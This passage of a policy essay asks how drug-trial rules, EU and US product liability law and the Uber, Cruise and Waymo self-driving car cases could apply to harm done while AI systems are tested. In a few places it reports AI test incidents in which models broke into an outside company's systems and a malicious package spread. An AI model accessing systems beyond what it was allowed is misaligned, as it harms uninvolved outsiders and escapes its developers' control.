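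The European Medicines Agency revised its 2007 guideline on first-in-human trials in 2017, after a French trial of a painkiller killed one healthy volunteer and seriously injured five (Van Bael & Bellis, *EMA Revises Guideline on Risk Identification and Mitigation*, 2017). The revision covers starting doses, pauses between participants and reviews of the data before each increase in dose. Its stopping rules are much simpler than O'Brien and Fleming's. In healthy volunteers, one serious adverse reaction that may be due to the drug is enough to halt dosing.

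### Harm that adds up across trials

All these controls apply to one trial at a time. London and Kimmelman (2019) argue in *Clinical Trial Portfolios* that a company or a research field can do a lot of avoidable harm even when reviewers find every trial acceptable. They define a drug's portfolio as all the trials that test it against different diseases. Ethics committees and monitoring boards have authority only over individual protocols, and no one has to justify the portfolio as a whole.

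Suppose a licensed drug shows strong promise against two more diseases and might work against eight others. Researchers could run two trials of 100 patients each, followed by a trial of 800 if either goes well. Or they could run ten trials of 100 patients each. Both plans allow for 1,000 patients, but the first exposes only 200 if the early results are bad, and any success leads to a trial large enough to guide doctors. The second enrolls 800 patients in trials with weak prospects and leaves any promising result unconfirmed. Doctors may start prescribing the drug on that evidence anyway, so unreliable trials can also harm patients who weren't in them.

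If ten trials start together, researchers running one can't use what the others find about side effects or doses. London and Kimmelman point out that companies have a financial reason to hurry, because their exclusive right to sell a drug runs out. Running trials in parallel is therefore faster and more profitable, but it injures more participants. Kimmelman and London's earlier *The Structure of Clinical Translation* argues that drug development is really about producing information, and that a trial is harder to justify if it starts too early to use the available information.

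More trials also mean more false positives. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking effective in each trial, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40% after 20 trials (1 − 0.975^20) and about 64% after 40. London and Kimmelman give 87% for 40 trials, but that figure fits a 5% chance per trial.

Two reviews of cancer drugs measured the total burden. *Benefit, Risk, and Outcomes in Drug Development* (Carlisle, Demko and colleagues, 2015) covered published trials of sunitinib given alone. *Inefficiencies and Patient Burdens in the Development of the Targeted Cancer Drug* (Mattina, Carlisle and colleagues, 2017) covered published trials of sorafenib, alone or with other drugs, for uses the FDA had not yet approved.

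| | Sunitinib | Sorafenib |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 103 | 203 |
| Patients | 9,092 | 11,355 |
| Patients whose tumours responded | 1,052 | 1,486 |
| Patients with severe or life-threatening toxicity | At least 1,245 | At least 2,618 |
| Deaths from drug toxicity | 98 | 108 |

The two columns aren't a fair comparison of the drugs, because 85 of the 108 deaths in the sorafenib trials were among patients taking it in combination with other drugs. The timing of the harm is more informative, because sorafenib's first two trials of effectiveness identified its first two uses, kidney and liver cancer, after 5 deaths and about 2% of the patients' total time in trials. Researchers went on to test it against 26 cancers and in 67 drug combinations, which led to only one more licence, for a type of thyroid cancer. Five cancers, including melanoma and breast cancer, each had more than five trials of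 effectiveness without success, and 56 patients died of toxicity in those trials.

Anyone judging sorafenib only as a licensed treatment for kidney and liver cancer would ignore nearly all of these deaths. But not all the later testing was wasteful. Mattina and colleagues accept that doctors needed to know whether the drug worked against other cancers it might plausibly treat, and failed trials can answer that. Most of the patients had cancers that had resisted other treatment, and those who got sorafenib in randomised trials generally survived about as long as those who didn't. The balance of risk and benefit stayed roughly stable across the sorafenib trials but worsened over time in the sunitinib trials.

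The clearest waste was in a smaller group of 32 phase 2 trials, which Mattina and colleagues identified as having limited value because they duplicated others, recruited too few patients or had promising results that nobody followed up. These trials enrolled 1,773 patients, of whom 9 died from toxicity. Some of the problems became clear only in hindsight, but the duplicate trials had all overlapped in time, so an ethics committee could have looked for them in public registries.

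London and Kimmelman propose that ethics committees ask for a summary of all the other trials of a drug before approving a new one. If dozens of attempts had failed, the committee could demand better evidence or make researchers wait for pending results. They also suggest that regulators discount impressive results from large portfolios of trials, which would give companies a reason to run fewer speculative ones. Monitoring boards, they add, may eventually have to cover whole portfolios. They admit that companies can't always foresee how a portfolio will grow. Cancelling a weak trial also doesn't guarantee that its money will go to a better one.

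### Applying the rules to AI

Several people have proposed regulating AI the way the FDA regulates drugs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the US Senate in May 2023 that AI should go through an FDA-like safety review before wide deployment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued in *Safe before sale* (2023) for scrutiny throughout development as well as approval before release. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell were more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), partly because the product is hard to define and harm from an AI model can spread.

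Drug regulation covers the testing of a drug as well as the review before its release. Kwon and Casper note that drug companies must submit protocols and results to the FDA before and during testing, while current AI rules mostly begin to apply when a developer releases a system outside the company. Giving an AI regulator the FDA's power to stop trials would achieve little unless developers also had to register their tests, because a regulator can't halt a test without advance notice of it.

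Existing ethics rules probably wouldn't fill the gap. The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) sets out the definitions in 45 CFR 46 for ethics committees. Research has to aim at generalisable knowledge, and work meant only to improve an organisation's own processes usually doesn't qualify. A human subject is a living person whom researchers study through direct contact or through identifiable private information. The participants in Anthropic's virology trial fit this definition, but a company whose servers a model breaks into does not. Even if an ethics committee reviewed a cybersecurity test, the approval criteria would direct it to consider risks to participants, and the test might have no participants.

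Some drug-trial controls would transfer well to AI, starting with preclinical testing. A developer can test an agent in a sealed simulation before giving it access to real systems. But a clean result doesn't prove that the agent is safe. Preclinical tests of TGN1412 missed the dangerous reaction because the monkeys couldn't show it. A simulation can also miss harm if the agent behaves differently there, or if the simulation leaves out systems the agent could damage.

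AI developers could also adopt an equivalent of small first doses by running one copy of an agent with few permissions, checking what it did, and only then running more copies or allowing more access. Giving a thousand copies full internet access at once would repeat the mistake of the ten-minute infusions. Deadlines for reporting accidents could also apply to AI developers, provided that they have to search their test records for accidents.

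An independent board could monitor AI tests if the developer gave it access to the records. But O'Brien and Fleming's boundaries would be of little use, because they require a comparison group and a fairly common outcome. Anthropic's first search found only about one break-in per 47,000 transcripts. The rule for healthy volunteers, which stops the trial after a single serious event, is a better model for harms this rare.

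The same rate shows why reviewers should look at a developer's AI tests together. A committee reviewing one run might accept a one in 47,000 chance of a break-in. But if the runs were independent, a developer that did 141,000 of them, the number Anthropic searched, would have about a 95% chance of at least one break-in. The runs weren't really independent, since the incidents shared a misconfiguration, but that strengthens the case for reviewing them together, because a reviewer who saw only one run could easily miss a fault common to thousands.

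Participants' consent to a test doesn't cover outsiders. The six men in London knew they were taking an experimental drug, even if nobody knew how dangerous it was. The security company whose database Anthropic's model entered hadn't agreed to any test, and it couldn't withdraw because it didn't know about the one under way. The EU AI Act requires consent for some tests in real-world conditions, but only from the people who take part.

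American drug law allows some research without consent. Under 21 CFR 50.24, doctors can test emergency treatments on patients who cannot consent, such as those who are unconscious, but the treatment must offer those patients a prospect of direct benefit. Researchers must also consult the community beforehand, publish their plans and set up an independent monitoring board. AI developers could take the same three steps, but an outsider whose computer a model attacks gets no direct benefit from the test.

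An AI developer also can't always say how many people a test might affect. A drug mostly stays in the bodies of the people who take it, so the TGN1412 protocol limited the number of men the antibody could injure to six. An agent on the open internet is more like a live vaccine that can spread to a participant's family. Fifteen systems installed the malicious package, but nothing in Anthropic's test plans limited the number to fifteen.

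That makes the EU's approach to compensation more relevant to AI than the American one. TeGenero filed for insolvency within months of its trial, and injured people can't recover much from an insolvent company without insurance. Requiring AI developers to carry insurance would help outsiders even though they never consented to the risk. This insurance would be harder to price than a drug trial's, because a trial's insurer knows how many people will take the drug. Claims may also be harder to make, because trial participants know whom to claim against and outsiders harmed by AI may not.

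## Product liability, which starts when a product reaches the market

Under strict product liability, someone harmed by an AI system doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. But it covers only products that have reached the market or gone into commercial use, so a person hurt in a test usually has to prove negligence.

In a product case, the court asks how safe the product was when the maker released it, which is close to the final-safety standard. However, the court can ask this about any released version, not only the last one, and it holds the maker liable only for injuries that have happened. After 10 million uses of each system, developer A has caused 50 units of harm, including 40 before release, and developer B has caused 35, including 5 before release. Product liability could therefore cover at most 10 of A's units and 30 of B's, so A would pay less even though it had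 caused more harm.

### What a claimant must prove in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Placing a product on the market means first supplying it for distribution or use in the Union in the course of business, even free of charge. Putting a product into service means first using it there in the course of business, if it hasn't already been placed on the market.

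The 1985 rules left it unclear whether software was a product, but the new ones explicitly include it. Lawmakers finalised this version of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) in September 2024. Its recitals, which explain the articles, class an AI system as a product even if people reach it only through the cloud, and its provider as a manufacturer. They do not class information as a product, which could cause disputes about chatbots, because the system is a product but a harmful answer looks like information. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it commercially.

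A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect, and adding warnings doesn't make it safe. Courts consider the product's foreseeable use and misuse, and any ability it has to keep learning after release. A maker that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour is responsible for any harm that behaviour causes.

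Proving a defect in an AI model could be very difficult, so the Directive gives claimants some help. Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the maker to hand over relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement or obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. They don't have to explain how the AI system works. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

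The Directive covers a fairly narrow range of damage. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. They can't claim for property used only for work or for data used for work. Companies can't claim for their own losses, so those whose systems AI models entered during tests in 2026 would have no claim under the Directive, even if the models had been on sale. The Directive doesn't cover privacy breaches either, so users whose data leaked in an accident like Meta's would have to rely on data-protection law.

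### When the product is judged

A maker can escape liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, or by showing that the defect probably arose after release. The second defence makes sense for a kettle that someone damages at home, but it would excuse many faults in software that the maker keeps changing.

The Directive therefore removes that defence if the defect comes from an update under the maker's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A product stays under the maker's control for as long as the maker can supply updates, so a developer that runs a model on its own servers remains responsible for it. The Directive doesn't oblige makers to issue updates, but they may have to pay damages if they don't. If an update is large enough to count as a substantial modification, the law treats the result as a new product. A model released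 in November 2026 would start under the old rules, but a substantial update in 2027 could bring it under the new ones.

The development-risk defence protects a maker that can prove scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a developer can't rely on its own ignorance. A developer would struggle to argue that a fault was undiscoverable if it had appeared in the developer's own tests. The test also covers knowledge throughout the period when the maker controls the product, which suggests that a developer still updating its model must keep up with new research on the model's faults.

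Countries can depart from this defence. According to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey from about August by the law firm Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it except for genetic engineering products. A person injured by an undiscoverable fault in an AI model could therefore win compensation under Finnish law but get none under German law.

Many countries are also late. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known public progress. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria had only a consultation draft five days before the deadline. A claimant generally can't enforce a directive directly against a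 private company, so courts in the late countries will have to interpret their existing laws in line with it as far as they can.

### American law and the moment of sale

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Many courts draw on the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the law published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Under the Restatement, a business that sells or distributes products is liable if one of them is defective at the time of sale or distribution and the defect injures someone or damages property.

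A seller is liable for a product that departs from its intended design, however careful the seller was. If the claim is that the design itself is defective, the claimant normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk. The policy writer Dean Ball points out in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that this makes design cases more like negligence than strict liability. In California, the seller may have to prove that the benefits of its design outweigh the risks. A product can also be defective because its instructions or warnings are inadequate.

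The idea of an alternative design fits some AI faults better than others. A claimant could argue that a developer should have written different standing instructions for its chatbot. But Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that training finds a model's internal settings by trial and error, so nobody designs them in the ordinary sense. If the complaint is that the developer tested too little before release, asking jurors about alternative designs could confuse them.

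Sellers may also have a duty to warn after the sale, although not every state accepts this. Under the Restatement, the duty depends on four conditions:

- The seller knows, or ought to know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
- It can identify the people who need a warning, and they are probably unaware of the risk.
- It can reach them with a warning they can act on.
- The risk is great enough to justify the cost of warning them.

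Most AI developers can message their users directly, so they would struggle to argue that a warning was impractical, though bystanders are much harder to reach. The Restatement is also more lenient than the EU about repairs. Under its rule, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government ordered a recall, or if the seller began one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly.

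### One model and three injuries

Suppose a company is building an agent that manages household devices. During a test, a badly configured connection lets the agent take over a stranger's boiler, and the hot water burns her.

In the EU, the company would argue that it had neither placed the agent on the market nor put it into service. The stranger could reply that the test was the agent's first commercial use, since the Directive treats a company that makes a product for its own use as a manufacturer. That argument would probably fail if the company was only testing the agent, but it would be stronger if the company had already been using the agent to run its offices in the EU, so the Directive may cover some internal use. In the United States she has no product claim, because the company hasn't sold or distributed anything.

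She could sue for negligence in either place, and the Directive leaves such national claims intact. She would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by leaving the test connected to the internet, and that this failure caused her burns. That could be difficult without access to the company's records. Ramakrishnan proposes that American courts let a case reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model clearly malfunctions or does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

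The company then fixes the connection and gives the agent free to 500 invited households. The agent misreads one user's thermostat, and he gets burned. He probably has a product liability claim in the EU, because giving a product away in the course of business still counts as placing it on the market. The label "beta" might lower the safety that people can expect, but the company can't rely on warnings alone or make the user sign away his rights.

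He probably has a claim in the United States too, since the Restatement covers businesses that give products away to promote them. But if the company had only lent the agent to an outside laboratory for safety tests, Ramakrishnan thinks product liability wouldn't apply. Beta users are somewhere between customers and testers, so the company's reasons for running the beta could affect their claims. The user could also sue for negligence over how the company ran the beta, for example if its staff had ignored reports of overheating from other households.

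Finally, the company releases the agent to everyone and later sends out an update that raises the water temperature too far, burning another user. In the EU, the company can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after release, because its own update caused the defect. An American court might treat the update as a new distribution and ask whether the agent was defective on that date, but the law on this is less settled. If the fault had been there from the start and the company discovered it later, the user could also claim that the company should have warned him.

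| Person injured | Product claim in the EU | Product claim in the US | What negligence adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger, during the test | Probably none | None | The main claim, if the company was careless |
| User, during the beta | Probably yes | Probably yes | A claim about how the company ran the beta |
| User, after the update | Yes | Probably yes | A claim about how it tested and monitored the update |

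Of these claims, only negligence is open to all three people. But it rarely compensates purely financial loss, so a company might still recover little after a test model entered its computers. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to financial and emotional harm when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing.

### How earlier harm enters a product case

The stranger's injury wouldn't increase the beta user's damages, but he might be able to use it as evidence. American courts generally admit earlier accidents to show that a company knew of a danger, if they are similar enough to the one in the lawsuit. A court might exclude the stranger's accident because it began with an open connection, while his began with a misread thermostat. If both had happened because the agent ignored a temperature limit, her accident would be strong evidence against the company.

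A near miss can be just as useful to him. If the agent had overheated an empty house during a test, nobody would have been hurt, but the company would have learned about the same fault. That could be enough to decide a case that depends on what the company knew.

Companies often have to disclose their test records before trial, when each side must give the other its evidence. In *USA Trends and Developments*, Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), who defend companies in such cases, imagine an app whose safety filters are off by default because the company's tests showed that users engaged less when the filters were visible. In their example, a vulnerable user comes to serious harm, and the claimant's lawyers show the jury the test results and the company's emails. A jury that thinks the company knowingly ignored a risk may award punitive damages on top of compensation.

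Even punitive damages can't be used in one person's lawsuit to punish a developer for all the harm it has caused. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a jury can't use them to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case. The jury can consider that harm only in deciding how bad the company's conduct was.

American courts are more cautious about using fixes as evidence. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant can't use a safety measure taken after their injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Otherwise, a company might delay a repair for fear of seeming to admit fault. A court can still allow evidence of the repair for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was possible if the company denies it. States have their own versions of this rule, and California's doesn't apply to strict product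 liability.

The rule protects only fixes made after the claimant's own injury. Suppose the company gives half the beta households a temperature limit in March, and a user in the other half is burned in April. He can use the March fix against the company. Staged deployment carries a particular risk of this because the developer corrects faults between stages, before later users are injured.

The EU Directive has no equivalent rule of evidence, but it provides that a later update or a better product doesn't by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. Because the Directive imposes strict liability, the developer's knowledge matters less than in an American case, unless the developer uses the development-risk defence.

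### What the drafts would change

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists four grounds for suing a developer: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise about the product, and the sale of a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue. A company that uses someone else's AI system would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* describes a ban on contract terms that waive a victim's rights or unreasonably limit liability.

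The Act would settle whether AI is a product, but it is less clear whether it would help someone hurt before release. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* points out that the Act would also cover lawsuits over harm that happened before it became law, which could be unfair to defendants. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

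The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, goes further in its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill of July 2026 for state legislatures. The bill would treat every frontier model as a product, its developer as the manufacturer, and harmful outputs as part of the product. A developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Any developer, distributor or business using the model could have to pay a victim in full if its conduct contributed to the harm, and could then recover the other responsible parties' shares from them.

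Under the most important change, a court deciding whether a model was defective would have to consider whether the developer had tested it thoroughly before release, retested it after significant changes, kept it secure and given people a practical way to stop it. The developer would also have to keep its records for at least six years after release. If records were missing, the court could assume the worst about whatever they would have covered. Under the bill, matching the state of the art wouldn't excuse a model if the developer's safety practices fell short in other ways.

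This gives carelessness during development more weight in a product case, but only as evidence about the model. The bill's definitions cover companies that use a model for their own purposes, so it might apply to some internal use. But it keeps existing product law and doesn't expressly drop the requirement of a sale or distribution. A court could still reject a product claim from the stranger burned in the test. She would then have to sue for negligence, which the bill still allows.

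The EU's AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have covered claims based on fault rather than on defective products. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. A claim based on fault doesn't depend on a sale, so these rules might have helped some people hurt before a system's release.

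Interest in the idea revived after the accidents of 2026. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that neither people nor businesses in Europe are fully protected when big AI companies run harmful experiments. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a new liability law that covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But a liability law would compensate victims, which a fine under the AI Act doesn't do.

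### Objections to using product liability

Ball mainly objects that liability could badly slow innovation, because American software has developed with very little of it. He would prefer contracts in which AI companies and their business customers share the risks, with the companies protected from tort claims in return. A reader replied on Ball's site that the hard question is what a careless developer owes an injured third party with whom it has no contract. The contracts Ball proposes could include compensation for bystanders, but a company running an internal test may have no customer and so no contract.

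Durbin, by contrast, expects lawsuits to make companies build safer products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office. This is plausible for common injuries but less convincing for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it owns, and Ball thinks managers tend not to think about such extreme losses.

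Ramakrishnan objects that product liability directs a jury's attention to the finished model and away from how the developer tested and monitored it. If a developer's staff fail to notice that a customer is using a model to plan a cyberattack, the model may have no defect and the fault may lie entirely with the staff. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor who favours product liability for AI, replies that claimants can use a developer's choices about data and testing to support a product claim. The Future of Life Institute's bill would write that into law, but a jury would still have to connect those choices to a defect in the model.

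Extending product liability to unreleased or non-commercial models could also make the wrong people liable. Everyone in a product's commercial supply chain can be liable for its defects. Ramakrishnan warns that if a free model released without a commercial motive counted as a product, a hobbyist who built a small app on it might have to pay for faults that only the original developer could have found.

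The EU's disclosure rules and the model bill's penalty for missing records discourage developers from hiding test results, but a developer that avoided testing for fear of lawsuits has no results to disclose. The model bill tries to address this by counting inadequate testing towards a finding of defect. That would give developers a reason to test more before release, but it wouldn't make them pay under product liability for harm to outsiders during those tests.

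## Self-driving cars tested on public roads

People who walk or drive near a self-driving car being tested are in much the same position as the stranger burned in the household agent's test, because they haven't bought the car or agreed to the test. The best-known numerical argument for accepting some harm along the way is also about self-driving cars. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made it in a 2017 RAND study, *The Enemy of Good*.

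### The case for starting early

Kalra and Groves asked whether the United States should allow self-driving cars into general use once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, or wait until they were 75% or 90% safer. They compared projected yearly road deaths with and without such cars.

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, list what a user of the model has to supply. The main inputs are the growth in miles driven, the changing safety of ordinary cars, the speed at which self-driving cars spread, and their safety at first and later on. The user also decides whether the new cars make people travel more and whether older ones can be upgraded. Leaving out those last two, the calculation comes down to

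lives saved in year *t* = *M*(*t*) × *h*(*t*) × *s*(*t*) × *g*(*t*).

*M* is the miles driven and *h* is the deaths per mile with human drivers, so *M* × *h* is the number of deaths without self-driving cars. Self-driving cars cover a share *s* of the miles and are safer than human drivers by a fraction *g*.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the many futures that the researchers tried.

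| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Year introduced | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Year when cars are about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Year when they cover 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

A much cruder calculation gives a similar ratio. If deaths without self-driving cars stay at 37,000 a year, roughly the 2016 figure, and adoption and safety both rise at a constant rate, early introduction saves about 780,000 lives by 2070 and late introduction about 400,000. RAND's totals are higher partly because it assumed people would travel more. In the cruder calculation, only about 53,000 of the 780,000 lives are saved before 2035, while the cars are still improving. Most of the benefit comes later, when the cars are nearly perfect and already common because they began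 spreading 20 years sooner.

Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. Introducing self-driving cars early saved more lives than introducing them later in every scenario over 30 years, and in nearly every scenario over 15 years, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

A car that is 10% safer than a human driver reduces total deaths from its first day, although it will kill some people who would otherwise have lived. Strictly, then, this argument doesn't accept more deaths now in return for fewer later. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, describe and criticise the bolder argument that future savings could justify a higher death rate in the short term. The same arithmetic would support that argument. If the cars started out 10% more dangerous than human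 drivers but still became 90% safer by 2035, the crude version of the calculation gives about 28 extra deaths in the first year and a half but still about 770,000 lives saved by 2070. Safety at introduction hardly affects the result, provided that everything afterwards goes to plan.

### How the assumptions have held up

Self-driving cars have spread much more slowly than in RAND's early scenario, and only a small number of robotaxis are in use. In that scenario, consumers were buying self-driving cars in 2020, and assuming linear growth, those cars would cover 12% of American miles by 2026. Waymo, the largest American operator, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a single year.

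RAND argued for early use partly on the grounds that self-driving cars learn from miles on the road, so small test fleets would improve slowly. Kalra and Groves found that waiting might do about as well if the cars could improve quickly without wide use, but they thought this implausible. Waymo has since come close to improving this way, as its cars now have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers but make up a tiny share of traffic. Waymo did need public roads as well as simulation, but its experience weakens the case for putting millions of cars barely safer than human drivers on the road so that they can learn.

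The model also adds up deaths regardless of who dies. Noah Goodall argues in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) that society might reject cars that were safer overall if they killed more cyclists. Koopman and Widen add that testing can move risk from future road users to present ones. The fairness of this shift is a separate moral question, but perceived unfairness also affects the forecast, because people who think they are bearing someone else's risk may oppose the cars.

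A claim that a self-driving car is "10% safer" than the average car can mislead. Koopman and Widen imagine a self-driving car that is safer only because it has automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. Its computer could still drive worse than a human would in the same car.

Kalra worried most about the assumption that an early crash wouldn't delay adoption. She told RAND that a backlash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life over time, and that the right time to introduce the cars was probably when they were somewhere between slightly better than the average human driver and nearly perfect. As a rough calculation, suppose an early crash kept the cars off the road until about 2035 and adoption then started again at the same slow pace. Starting early would then save no more lives by 2070 than waiting until 2040.

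The backlash so far has been narrower than that. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), says that two crashes, one involving Uber and the other Cruise, reduced public confidence and shut down self-driving programmes. Waymo kept expanding after both.

### Uber in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigated the crash.

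According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 45 mph and was more than 100 metres away. But the system never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Smart Cities Dive reports that it kept changing its classification of her, and that Uber hadn't programmed it to react to jaywalkers. The system registered that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

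Uber's design then ruled out emergency braking, because braking could no longer prevent the crash, and left the response to the operator. By a rough calculation, hard braking could still have reduced the speed at impact from 39 mph to below 30. The operator was looking down towards her phone, and Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

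Uber had removed several protections that might have saved Herzberg. It had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Fortune reported that the unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. People who supervise a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention, and the NTSB found that Uber had done too little to prevent this.

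The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. These findings don't settle liability, because the NTSB doesn't assign blame and federal law keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages.

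Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable, although the company had chosen to rely on one operator's attention. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash, and in 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving unit.

Uber later improved its system and told the NTSB that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. But people cross roads away from crosswalks every day, and Uber could have tested for this in simulation or on a closed track, so it is hard to argue that her death was necessary to make cars safer.

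### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary already selling rides to the public. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as its designers intended after a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, analysed the crash in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). He found that the Cruise car had several possible ways to avoid hitting the pedestrian. Its software lost track of her after the first collision and didn't detect her under the car, although one camera could see part of her legs. Cruise could have prevented the dragging by requiring any car that hit a pedestrian to stay still until a remote worker approved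 its moving. It could also have kept safety drivers in the cars for longer.

Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) uses an outside report commissioned by Cruise to describe what happened next. Contractors on the remote assistance team seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, and Cruise's crisis team worked it out early the next morning. Cruise then failed to volunteer this information to regulators. The report blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

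Cruise paid separately for the injury and for the way it reported it.

| Who acted | Consequence for Cruise | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Suspended its permits to test and operate cars without a driver, October 2023 | Unsafe cars and misleading safety information |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty, 2024 | Reporting |
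| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | $1.5 million penalty, 2024 | Reporting |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine, 2024 | Reporting |
| Injured woman | Settlement, reportedly $8 million to $12 million | The crash |

The three fines, about $2.1 million in total, were all for what Cruise told or failed to tell the authorities. The DMV's suspension is harder to classify because the department cited both the safety of the cars and Cruise's disclosures. It acted three weeks after the crash, once it had obtained the full video, so it is unclear whether Cruise would have kept its permits if it had reported honestly on the first day. Losing them did much more damage than the fines. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

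Punishing bad reporting this heavily makes sense if regulators depend on companies for information. A company that expects to lose its permit for any serious crash has a reason to hide one, so the penalty for hiding a crash has to be harsher than the penalty for the crash itself.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo publishes the most detailed safety record in the industry. Its figures for the 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026 are as follows.

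| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, using reports it must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police records from the areas where it operates, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because it assumes people fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

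The figure for serious injuries is based on about 3 Waymo crashes; human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Waymo hasn't yet driven far enough to compare deaths separately. At the national rate cited by Koopman and Widen, one death per 74 million miles, human drivers would cause about four deaths over that distance.

Waymo's researchers have published their method in peer-reviewed journals, most recently in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* gives the paper's main result as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers.

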